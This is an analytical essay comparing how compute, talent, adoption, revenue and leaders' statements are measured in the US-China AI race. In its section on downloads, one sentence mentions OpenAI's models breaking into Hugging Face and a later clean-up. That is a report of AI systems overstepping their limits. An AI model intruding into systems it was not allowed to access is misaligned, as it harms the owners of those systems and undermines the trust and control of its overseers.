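Every AI server sold therefore counts until it is six years old, whether it is in a large cluster, a hospital or a storeroom. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts only systems on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 Nvidia chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of them. CAICT's figure of 60 Chinese "intelligent computing centres" in 2023 includes any centre with at least 500 AI cards.

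Suppose one country has a single cluster of 100,000 chips and another has 200 centres with 500 of the same chips each. The two countries tie under CAICT's method, but under the other method the first country has all the compute.

The better method depends on the purpose. According to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025), training a large foundation model takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end cards, while small and medium-sized centres are enough for adapting models or running finished ones. An analyst should therefore count big clusters to judge which country can train the next frontier model, but has good reason to count every server when estimating how much AI a country's hospitals and factories can run.

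Even among AI servers, the unit matters. CAICT's 2025 edition contains enough figures to work out China's share for 2023 in three ways.

| What is counted | China | World | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of six years' AI servers | 289 EFLOPS | 875 EFLOPS | 33% |
| AI servers shipped in 2023 | 330,000 | 1.18 million | 28% |
| Spending on AI servers in 2023 | $9.4 billion | $47 billion | 20% |

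The figures come from different market researchers, whose categories may not match exactly, but the pattern makes sense. The six-year total includes years when China bought a larger share of the world's servers, and the low share of spending suggests that buyers in China bought cheaper machines on average.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* has a different weakness, its limited coverage. Its data come largely from company announcements and public lists, and include only about 10% of the performance of all AI chips produced until 2025. If owners in China announce fewer of their systems, the dataset understates China's share. But this bias would have to be very large to hide a tie between China and the United States. The dataset would have to include about 17% of American computing power and only 3% of Chinese, assuming it covers other countries at the average rate. It also misses much of Google's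 computing power, because Google says little about where it installs its own chips.

### Long numbers, short numbers and idle machines

AI chips calculate faster at lower precision, that is, with numbers that use fewer bits. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 chip performs about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as standard 32-bit ones. A total in EFLOPS therefore means little without the precision used.

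Chinese sources differ by a factor of eight on the country's intelligent computing power in 2024. China's industry ministry put it at 90 EFLOPS at the end of the year, China Daily reported. The market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur put it at 725.3 EFLOPS, according to the journalist Gu Yekai (谷业凯). Numerical precision probably explains much of the difference. CAICT labels the ministry's overall total for 2023 as 32-bit, while *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels a figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 as 16-bit. The ministry and IDC may also count different equipment. For 2023, CAICT gives overall totals of 230 EFLOPS in China's data centres and 435 EFLOPS in all the servers and supercomputers it counts.

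Mixing these numbers can produce absurd results. For example, dividing IDC's 725 EFLOPS by CAICT's 32-bit world total for 2023 would give China 83% of the world's AI compute.

Measuring computing power at a different numerical precision can change a ranking only when countries own different kinds of chips, because converting every chip at the same rate leaves each country's share unchanged. Suppose country A has 100 chips that can each do 1,000 units of 16-bit work or 60 of 32-bit work, and country B has 150 chips that can each do 400 or 100. A leads by 100,000 to 60,000 in 16-bit work, and B leads by 15,000 to 6,000 in 32-bit work. The 16-bit ranking is more useful for training AI models, since developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training, and partly to 8-bit, between 2019 and 2025.

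All these figures describe what the chips could do at full speed. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes that large training runs reach about 40% of the theoretical maximum. Some chips are hardly used. CAICT reported in November 2025 that the use of China's AI computing centres varied widely, and said that those built by local governments and state-backed platforms in particular needed to deliver more value. In 2022, servers filled only 58% of the rack space in the country's data centres.

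Differences in use can also reverse a ranking. A country that uses 70% of 100 units of computing capacity gets more done than one that uses 40% of 150. But a government with an urgent need could put idle capacity to work, provided the chips are good enough and close enough together. A military planner might therefore prefer to count total rated capacity, while an economist might count only the capacity in use.

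### The owner, the site and the tenant

A chip can also be owned by a company from one country, located in a second and used by a company from a third. Suppose American companies own and use 300 units of compute in the United States, and Chinese companies own and use 250 in China. An American cloud company builds a cluster of 100 units in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese developer.

| Whose compute is it? | United States | China | Malaysia |
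|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's | 400 | 250 | 0 |
| The host country's | 300 | 250 | 100 |
| The tenant's | 300 | 350 | 0 |

The United States leads when clusters are counted by owner or by location, and China leads when they are counted by tenant. Each rule is reasonable, because all three parties have some control over the cluster in Malaysia. The Chinese developer can train a model on it today, the American owner can end the contract, perhaps on Washington's orders, and Malaysia can cut off the power or seize the building. Washington has curbed Chinese companies' renting of chips elsewhere in Asia, which suggests that it thinks tenants matter.

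*Trends in AI Supercomputers* assigns computing capacity by where the chips are located, which gives the United States 75% and China 15%. If Chinese companies rented every chip outside the two countries, they would use 25% of the total. To draw level with the United States, they would also have to rent a third of the capacity inside it. Counting chips by user instead of location could therefore change the size of the American lead, but Chinese companies would have to rent an implausible amount of capacity to change who leads.

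Counting compute by owner gives a similar result. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures exclude other American owners, so the total American share is higher.

Whether compute is counted by owner or by tenant matters more when comparing companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use. A ranking by ownership would put the cloud companies at the top and leave out much of the compute available to their tenants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore began estimating in September how much compute five leading developers use, whoever owns it. Five developers are too few for a national total by tenant, but the estimates allow a fairer comparison between laboratories.

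### Chips now, electricity later

China's newest official total is much larger than the earlier ones. The National Data Administration put the country's intelligent compute at 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If that is a 16-bit figure, like the one for June, it equals the capacity of about 1.6 million H100 chips, or eight times Colossus as of March 2025. It would also mean that China doubled its capacity in six months and exceeded IDC's 2025 forecast of 1,037 EFLOPS by about half. That growth may be real, but a change in what officials count could also explain the increase.

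Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. The change followed a pause in Nvidia's official exports after the United States tightened its controls, so Huawei's share could have risen even if China's total supply had shrunk. Epoch also warns that the comparison uses rated performance, which may not reflect how well the chips perform in practice.

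Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put China's share of AI compute at around 11%, measured in gigawatts of power. Gigawatts are convenient because companies announce data centres in them, but they overstate the share of a country whose chips are less efficient. If the chips in China did half as much work per watt as those elsewhere, 11% of the power would provide only about 6% of the computing capacity.

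The current estimates all put the US ahead in AI compute, but they differ on the size of the lead. CAICT's shares for 2023 imply a ratio of 1.3 to 1, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* implies 5 to 1, and Dan Wang's estimate implies 7 to 1. Tao cites a RAND estimate that the American advantage in clusters of high-performance chips could be as much as tenfold. A Chinese optimist has to use old data to claim that China currently leads in AI compute.

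Claims about the future need a separate assessment, because China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Some Chinese analysts treat energy as part of the contest over compute. *全球重点区域算力竞争态势分析报告（2025年）* (2025), a report by an industry association's data-centre committee (中国通信工业协会数据中心委员会), defines that contest to include power supply, talent, policy and applications as well as chips.

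But electricity can't calculate anything without chips. Roughly,

usable compute = the smaller of (what the chips can do) and (what the power supply can run)

Colossus needed an estimated 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 1.6 million H100 equivalents in China's official total would need 2.4 gigawatts. Even if Chinese chips needed three times as much power for the same work, that would be about 7 gigawatts, a small fraction of the generating capacity China added in a single year. Solar and wind farms produce far less than their rated capacity on average, and the rest of the economy needs electricity too, but power does not limit China's compute today, and more of it would add almost no compute until China has more chips.

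Electricity could matter a great deal later. The power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every 13 months between 2019 and 2025. If that continued, the largest system would need around 7 gigawatts by March 2030, a much larger share of the 54 gigawatts the United States adds in a year than of the 540 China adds. So if China can make or buy enough good chips, it will probably find it easier than the United States to power them.

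### One researcher, two countries

People are even harder to assign to a country than chips are. A researcher born in Wuhan, with a first degree from Beijing and a doctorate from Stanford, may now work for an American laboratory in San Francisco.

| Counting rule | Country that gets the point |
|---|---|
| Birth | China |
| First degree | China |
| Doctorate | United States |
| Place of work | United States |
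| Employer's home country | United States |

If she moved to a Chinese company's California office, the last point would go to China, even though she would still be working in the United States. If she returned to Beijing to work for a Chinese laboratory, China would gain the last two points, but her doctorate would still count for the United States.

Enough AI researchers study in one country and work in another that the ranking of China and the United States depends on which is counted. For its Global AI Talent Tracker, the think tank MacroPolo traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 47% of them had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Someone worried about where the next generation will come from can cite the degree figures, while someone who wants to know who is building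 models now can cite the workplace figures.

The size of the American lead in talent also depends on how selective the group is. Among roughly the top 2% of researchers in MacroPolo's data, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China, a much larger American lead than in the wider group. Research papers show a similar pattern. In Stanford HAI's 2026 survey, China's share of the world's AI papers was more than twice that of the United States, but Qian and Liu cite an earlier edition in which the United States produced 50 of the 100 most-cited papers and China 34.

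Nobody has settled how many ordinary engineers are worth one elite researcher. A few exceptional people may matter most for inventing a new training method, while fitting AI into thousands of factories takes many competent engineers.

MacroPolo's figures are from 2022, and people have moved since. Stanford HAI's 2026 survey reported a fall in the number of AI researchers moving to the United States. That number is a *flow*, the people who arrive in a year, and it can fall sharply while the *stock*, the people already there, barely changes. If a country has 100,000 researchers, and 10,000 arrive and 4,000 leave each year, a 75% drop in arrivals, to 2,500, shrinks the stock by 1,500 in the first year. A pessimist can report the 75% drop, while an optimist can report that the country still has 98.5% as many researchers as before.

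The stock of researchers better indicates what laboratories can do this year, and the flow better indicates what they will be able to do in ten years. Even if the stock is stable, a country can lose ground if the best people stop coming or if those who leave take valuable knowledge with them. The Wuhan-born researcher counts fully towards the United States when researchers are counted by place of work, but whether she stays depends partly on visas, pay and politics.

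Talent also overlaps with the other measures. American laboratories can afford to hire engineers from China, so some of the American lead in talent reflects a lead in money. An index that added talent and money would count that part of the lead twice.

### What a chip buys

Compute and talent matter because people expect them to produce capability, and expect capability to produce wealth or power. People disagree about how much capability compute and talent produce, and about how much wealth or power follows from it.

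For the second step, CAICT estimated in its 2023 edition that every yuan invested in computing power led to three or four yuan of economic output. Its evidence includes a strong correlation between countries' compute and their GDP. Of the 20 countries with the most compute in 2022, 17 were also among the 20 largest economies. But rich countries can afford more servers, so the correlation would exist even if the servers did nothing for growth. In the 2025 edition, CAICT reported that the effect of computing power on growth had weakened in 2023. It blamed the world economy, diminishing returns, a delay of one to three years before new capacity adds to growth, and disappointing demand for new applications.

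Qian and Liu's simulation shows how much a forecast can depend on the assumed rate of conversion. In the scenario where China catches up technologically, they hold the efficiency of American AI at 688 units and let China's approach it. They calculate China's efficiency as

688 ÷ (1 + the American performance lead)

An average benchmark lead over China of 21.7% at the end of 2023 gives China 565, and a lead of 3.4% a year later gives it 665. Fitting a curve to these results and extending it raises China's projected output substantially. But a score that is 3.4% lower doesn't mean a model produces 3.4% less, and two years of a narrowing gap are weak evidence for a long-run trend.

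The argument over DeepSeek in early 2025 was about the first step, from compute to capability. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model said that training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Many people compared this with the billions that American companies were spending and concluded that chips mattered much less than they had thought.

The comparison set one training run against whole companies. DeepSeek had stated that its figure left out earlier research and experiments, which can take a lot of compute. The largest company-owned supercomputers have consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the biggest final training runs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs, and that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories.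 He was a competitor and a supporter of export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement, but the distinction between the cost of one run and a company's total spending is valid regardless of his motives.

Efficiency like DeepSeek's can cancel a rival's lead in chips only until the rival adopts the same methods. A developer with a fifth of its rival's compute matches its rival's effective compute if its methods are five times as efficient. Once the rival copies those methods, it again has five times as much effective compute. DeepSeek had published its methods for anyone to use.

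## Deployment: users, revenue, downloads and robots

A developer can download DeepSeek's models in an afternoon, but hospitals, factories and offices may take years to reorganise their work around them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks this slower process of adoption will decide the contest between the United States and China. In a South China Morning Post interview excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he describes a "diffusion marathon" in which AI becomes part of an economy over decades.

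### Inventing a technology or spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding writes about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that nearly every industry can use. A country that dominates the industry making such a technology earns profits there, but its whole economy becomes more productive only when other industries adopt the technology too, which takes decades and many engineers who can adapt it. Suppose a technology makes any firm that adopts it 20% more productive. If firms producing a tenth of the inventing country's output adopt it, that country's economy gains 2%. A rival that copies the technology late but spreads it to half of its economy gains 10%.

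People often use this theory to argue that China is ahead, but Ding argued in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. He also argued that assessments of national power pay too much attention to new inventions.

According to the opposing theory, whoever first builds the most capable system will gain a decisive advantage. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes American strategy as a bet that frontier capability brings "unassailable strategic advantage". The argument is that, unlike electricity, an AI system as good as a skilled engineer could adapt itself to each factory. It could also do AI research, so its owner might build the next system sooner than its rivals and turn a lead of months into a much larger one. Eventually the owner might be able to disable rivals' networks or weapons,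 and then it would hardly matter how many of their factories used AI. JPMorganChase's analysts think the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software vulnerabilities could widen differences in capability "overnight", though they also expect China to develop something comparable.

The Cipher Brief's April 2026 opinion article *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* rejects this view. It argues that competitors keep replicating each other's advances, and that no single threshold in AI gives anyone a decisive, let alone permanent, advantage.

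The right measure of who leads depends on whether the task that matters requires a minimum level of capability. Suppose country A's systems have a capability of 100 and do a fifth of the work they could do, while country B's have a capability of 90 and do two fifths. If the benefits are proportional to both capability and use, B gets 36 units and A gets 20. But if the task is breaking into a well-defended network, and only systems above 95 can do it, B fails however widely it uses its systems. Adoption matters at least as much as test scores in the first case, but in the second it matters far less than test scores, compute and the date when a laboratory's own staff get a new model.

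### Who uses AI

Even people who accept Ding's theory have to decide how to measure adoption. CSIS collected three surveys that compare the two countries, and China Innovation Watch sets China's official internet survey beside one by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Survey | Share that uses AI | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations, generative AI | 83% | 65% |
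| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents, for work (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age population | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Official Chinese survey, December 2025; St. Louis Fed, November 2025 | Whole population in China, working-age adults in the US, generative AI | 42.8% | 54.6% |

China leads by 18 points in the first row, the two countries are almost level in the second, and the United States leads by 11 or 12 points in the others. But in the first survey, American organisations were slightly ahead on the stricter measure of "fully implementing" AI.

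McKinsey's figures appear to be shares of people, although CSIS describes them as shares of organisations. In Greater China, 25% of respondents used AI regularly for work and 31% used it both for work and privately, which adds up to 56%. The North American figures, 15% and 42%, add up to 57%.

Microsoft estimates that a larger share of working-age people use AI in the United States than in China, but China has more users. CSIS calculates from Microsoft's percentages that 150.4 million working-age people use AI in China and 57.9 million in the United States. The share better shows how far AI has spread through an economy, but a company looking for customers or data may care more about the total.

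The last row compares different populations. China's survey includes children and retired people, while the American one covers only working-age adults. CSIS's calculation implies that China has about 977 million people of working age. If all 602 million Chinese users in the official survey were of working age, 62% of that group would use generative AI, and China would lead. It would still lead if at least 533 million of those users, or 89%, were of working age. The surveys' age limits may differ slightly, but changing the denominator alone could reverse the ranking.

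The official survey counts anyone who used a generative AI product in the previous six months. Its total is four times Microsoft's estimate for about the same period, so the two don't measure the same kind of use.

*61% vs. 26%* (2026), an opinion article by Tian Feng for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, has two numbers in its headline that appear in none of these surveys. In the headline, they are "the number behind the real US-China AI divide", with no indication of what they are percentages of or which country has the 61%. Readers would need both facts to compare the numbers with the figures in the table.

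Estimates for the United States alone vary almost as much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a Census Bureau estimate that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and another survey in which 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The Census Bureau's figure stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. But NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives 69% for businesses in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia together, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives.

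Firm size could explain part of the difference, because large firms adopt AI more often. A hypothetical economy might have ten firms with 1,000 workers each and 90 firms with ten each. If eight of the large firms and ten of the small ones use AI, only 18% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 74% of the workers.

Depending on which result they prefer, people can make China look far ahead by comparing the Census Bureau's 18% with the 83% for Chinese organisations, or give the United States the lead by comparing the executives' 69% with McKinsey's 56%. The executives also reported only small effects on employment and productivity so far, and Ding's theory is ultimately about productivity.

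The Chinese government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for 70% penetration of AI agents and intelligent devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, Minval Politika's Russian version of a Foreign Policy article, points out that it remains unclear what these percentages mean. If officials don't define the target in advance, they can later choose a definition that makes them appear to have met it.

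### How deeply organisations use it

The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said in October that China was "many steps ahead" in bringing AI into the real economy. A Russian version of an article from the American magazine *Foreign Affairs*, published by Minval Politika, argues the opposite. When small Chinese hospitals tried to use DeepSeek's model, they lacked the computer systems to collect and process the data it needed. Many hospitals, especially in the countryside, still kept patients' records on paper, whereas 95% of American doctors used electronic records. Many Chinese institutions also ran DeepSeek on bulky stand-alone machines instead of connecting it to their existing software. A survey could count such a hospital as an adopter even if it never used the model on patient records.

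American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. These are reasons to expect American offices and hospitals to adopt AI faster, but they don't measure adoption, and they may be poor guides to adoption in factories. Global Times' *US’ AI boom fails to revive its industrial base* describes a Chinese steel company, Shougang Jingtang, whose AI system diagnoses equipment failures and gives workers a repair plan. A survey of chatbot use might not count a steelworker who follows that plan.

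### Two million robots

China's lead in industrial robots is much clearer. In 2024, Chinese factories had 2,027,200 robots in operation and American factories had 393,700, according to CSIS. China also accounted for 54% of the world's new installations that year, according to International Federation of Robotics data cited by The Cipher Brief. Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony* puts China's annual installations at nearly nine times the American number. China has only about five times as many robots in operation, so the gap in the total number is still growing.

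China has about 2.1 robots per thousand working-age people and the United States about 1.8, based on the populations implied by CSIS's figures. The total number of robots matters for how much a country can manufacture in a crisis, while robots per person are a better guide to how far automation has spread.

A robot can also do useful work without any AI, for example by repeating the same welds thousands of times. Robot counts therefore measure automation, and at best show where AI might later be useful. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a RAND study of firms that develop AI. American firms were more concentrated in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese firms in robotics, self-driving cars, manufacturing, transport and energy. This is the kind of specialisation that Santos-Pinto and Sobel model. But RAND counted developers,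 and two countries with the same number of robotics firms could have very different numbers of robots in use.

### Downloads count only what people can download

By April 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 new models from them, according to The Cipher Brief. JPMorganChase also assesses that Chinese open-weight models are capturing global market share.

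But a ranking by downloads leaves out most of the leading American models, which are closed. OpenAI could have a billion people using its best closed model and record no downloads for it. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A test server that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year but no users, while a company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers.

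A model's user and its maker can also be in different countries. Airbnb, an American company, uses the Chinese model Qwen for customer service. Whether the United States or China gets credit for that depends on whether adoption is counted by the user's country or the supplier's. CSIS warns that comparisons of adoption partly credit America with success that came from Chinese models. CEPA gives the example of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was the model that worked for the clean-up after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the main repository for open models.

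Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that affordability, access and agency guide African developers' choice of model, more than which country leads at the frontier. A model that ranks tenth on a benchmark could be these developers' first choice if it were cheap and they could run it themselves.

### Money in and money out

Stanford HAI found that private investment in AI in 2025 was more than twenty times higher in the United States than in China, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. The Chinese figure excludes state money such as government guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Even if the funds had spent all of that in 2025, China's total would have been $196 billion, still below the American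 total, so leaving them out affects the size of the American lead much more than the ranking.

Unlike investment, which reflects what people expect AI to earn, revenue measures what customers already pay for it. But revenue depends on price as well as use. CEPA reports that DeepSeek charges roughly 28 cents for output from its V4 Flash model that would cost $25 from Anthropic's best coding model. At those prices, DeepSeek would have to sell about 89 times as much output to earn the same revenue, so a revenue ranking would put Anthropic ahead even if DeepSeek's customers used fifty times as much.

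### Companies with different things to count

OpenAI can cite its weekly users, and Anthropic its revenue growth. Chinese companies also have favourable figures, several of which appear in The Cipher Brief. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot had more than 100 million daily users. Z.ai (Zhipu) earned over 60% of its revenue from helping businesses deploy AI, while MiniMax earned roughly 70% of its revenue from customers abroad who connect its models to their own software.

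Weekly and daily user counts aren't comparable. If 70 million people each open an app once a week, and their visits are spread evenly across the days, the app has 70 million weekly users and 10 million daily users. Neither figure shows whether people pay or how heavily they use the app, which could range from asking for a recipe to running an agent all night.

Growth rates favour small companies. A company that goes from $1 billion to $5 billion in revenue has grown by 400%, while one that goes from $20 billion to $40 billion has grown by 100% but added five times as much revenue.

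AI companies often state their revenue as an annualised figure, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that earned $1 billion last month, after growing by 10% a month for a year, would report annualised revenue of $12 billion but would have earned about $7.5 billion over the past twelve months. A company with steady sales of $1 billion a month would report the same figure and would have earned the full $12 billion.

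Revenue comparisons also depend on how laboratories count sales made through cloud companies. Suppose laboratories A and B each make half of their sales through a cloud partner that keeps 30% of what those customers pay. A's customers spend $10 billion, and A reports all of it (gross revenue). B's customers spend $10.5 billion, but B leaves out the partner's share and reports about $8.9 billion (net revenue). A appears to be ahead although B sells more.

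Readers can correct for this only if they know which method each company uses. Figures from unnamed sources often omit the method, and without an audit nobody outside the company can check what it has counted. A gap of 10 or 20% between two companies' annualised revenues could therefore come entirely from differences in accounting.

### Adoption on the battlefield

Military adoption matters more to a rival than the number of office workers using chatbots, but it is much harder to observe. CEPA considers Ukraine the leader in battlefield adoption. Drones there can navigate and strike on their own when Russian jamming cuts their link to a pilot, and CEPA reports that this has raised the success rate of strikes from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. Those figures compare the worst rate before with the best rate after, so the typical improvement is probably smaller.

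If an older kind of drone has a success rate of 20% and a newer kind 80%, an army needs 500 of the older drones or 125 of the newer ones to hit 100 targets. An analyst who counted drones would rank the army with 500 far above the army with 125, although both could hit the same number of targets.

Satellites and spies may be able to count drones or the factories that make them, but the drones' success rate depends on software and on the enemy's jamming. Ukraine learns its drones' success rate by using them in combat. The United States and China can test their drones against their own jammers, but each can only estimate how well its drones would work against the other's.

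JPMorganChase notes that neither government has an incentive to disclose its progress or its constraints. An army might deter a rival by publishing its drones' success rate, but explaining how they get through jamming would help the rival stop them. So each side may know its own trial results in detail but have to guess at the other's.

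## What actors say about their position, and whether they flatter themselves

On 10 January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, told a conference in Beijing that China's gap with the United States "might still be widening". Three days later, Donald Trump also put the United States ahead, telling CBS that it was leading China "by a tremendous amount".

If vague measures make actors too optimistic about their own position, rivals would often disagree about who leads. Each would emphasize the measure on which it does best, conclude that it leads, and believe that conclusion. Public statements can show whether actors choose flattering measures and claim to lead, but they are poor evidence of what actors believe.

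### Twelve claims about who leads

PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* compares Trump's claim with those of American executives and officials. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is a translated transcript of the Beijing conference. DeepSeek describes its position in two technical reports, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table adds statements by other officials, companies and Chinese state media. Its last column is a judgement about what each speaker might gain if people believed the claim.

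| Date | Speaker | Who is ahead, and by how much | Measure | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | US, by three to six months | Models | Opposed strict export controls |
| September 2025 | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | US, by "nanoseconds" | None given | Sells chips that export controls restrict |
| 2025 | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | US, with DeepSeek "trailing far behind" | CAISI's tests | Credit for the administration |
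| December 2025 | DeepSeek | Closed models, by a growing margin | Complex tasks | Offered its own methods as a remedy |
| January 2026 | Tang Jie | US, by a margin that may be growing | Models | Chinese laboratories wanted more chips |
| January 2026 | Donald Trump | US, "by a lot" | None given | Credit for his policies |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | US, by six months | Models | Unclear |
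| April 2026 | DeepSeek | Frontier models, by three to six months | Reasoning benchmarks | Promoting its own model |
| June 2026 | David Sacks | US, by six to nine months | None given | Opposed new regulation |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, margin not given | Its own set of tests | Planned to sell shares |
| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | US, by two to three months | Large models | Works in Chinese AI |
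| October 2026 | China Daily | US, by about 3% | One benchmark | State newspaper |

All twelve claims put American models ahead, and the speakers disagree only about how far ahead they are. This doesn't fit the prediction that each side will claim to lead. However, most of these are statements that the English-language press reported, so boasts meant for a Chinese audience may be missing.

### Modest about rank, generous about distance

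The evidence better supports a weaker prediction, that an actor that admits to trailing will understate how far it trails. DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning benchmarks. TNW's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* calls this candour unusual for a model release. But CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says it "feels further" than DeepSeek admitted.

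DeepSeek still could have claimed a smaller lag than it did, since CAISI estimated that the benchmarks DeepSeek published implied a lag of only two months. DeepSeek also reported an internal test of agents in which V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about seven months old, and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, then about five months old. That test implied a lag not far from CAISI's own estimate.

DeepSeek was less even-handed in its December report, judging its own model more generously than open models as a group. It wrote that the gap between closed and open models appeared to be widening and listed three weaknesses of open models, including too little computing power for the later stages of training. It then presented V3.2 as a remedy that performed comparably to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. But on Epoch AI's index, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which was four months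 older than GPT-5.

Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Both figures make China's progress look larger than it does on Epoch's index. From the start of 2023, the lag on that index never exceeded 14 months, and in autumn 2026 Epoch still put it at six to seven months.

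China Daily also chose a measure on which China leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, and handled about 85 trillion tokens there in 30 days. That count excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The bias account predicts this kind of selective emphasis, although the article still reports that China is behind overall.

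Trump didn't say what measure he was using when he claimed that America leads China in AI "by a lot," which makes the claim hard to check. PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because experts put Chinese models only months behind, while the American advantage in chips was much larger. If he meant computing power, "by a lot" was a fair description.

### Americans who play down America's lead

Optimistic bias is a weaker explanation for what Sacks and Huang said, since both described their own side's lead as small. Self-interest could explain this. Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China, and the export controls look futile if China is only nanoseconds behind despite them.

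But a large lead can also justify selling chips, because a country that is far ahead can help its rival a little and stay ahead. On the day of Trump's CBS interview, his administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its second most powerful AI chips, the H200s. Opposite claims about the gap can support the same policy, so knowing what a speaker wants is often not enough to predict which claim he will make.

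In 2025 Sacks said that the United States was "only maybe three to six months" ahead of China, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. That June he argued that overly strict export controls could backfire. In January 2026 he said pessimism was endangering the US lead, according to Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. By June he saw the danger in an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

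His estimate of the lead had grown by three months in a year, which should have been reassuring. Yet he still said "only" and still concluded that the government should interfere less. This suggests that the number had little influence on his conclusion, but it doesn't prove that he was insincere. Someone who thinks any lead under a year is fragile would draw the same conclusion from both numbers.

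### Kimi K3 as a warning and as a reassurance

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it claimed frontier-level performance but said the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The next day, the American outlet Axios made a stronger claim for China in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), although it added in the article that newer American models could restore some of that lead.

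Sacks responded on X that same Friday. He called K3 "concerning" because it was the first Chinese model to take first place on Arena's frontend coding board and it scored "at or near the frontier" elsewhere. He blamed bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He could have written a calmer post by citing Moonshot's own admission that it trailed two American models. Instead, he stressed the test on which his country had just lost, which is the opposite of what the bias account predicts.

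On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was "significantly below" the best American models at hacking. Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the evaluation to argue that America was still ahead. He had interpreted an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek the same way, saying in a statement published by NIST that "American AI dominates".

Sacks and Lutnick used different measures, web design and hacking, and neither shows which country is ahead overall. Their conclusions are also compatible, because Sacks's warning that Americans might "watch our lead evaporate" implies that they still had one.

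Both men also credited President Trump's AI policies. Lutnick cited the AI Action Plan when he introduced the DeepSeek evaluation, and Sacks told Axios he believed the United States would win if it stuck with Trump's approach. That forecast is hard to refute, because a loss could always be blamed on some departure from the approach.

Other commentators also found support in K3 for things they already believed. TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose* collects several reactions:

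- The investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks and added that American immigration policy was scaring away talent.
- Gavin Baker, who runs an investment firm, thought K3 was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for chipmakers, cloud companies and software.
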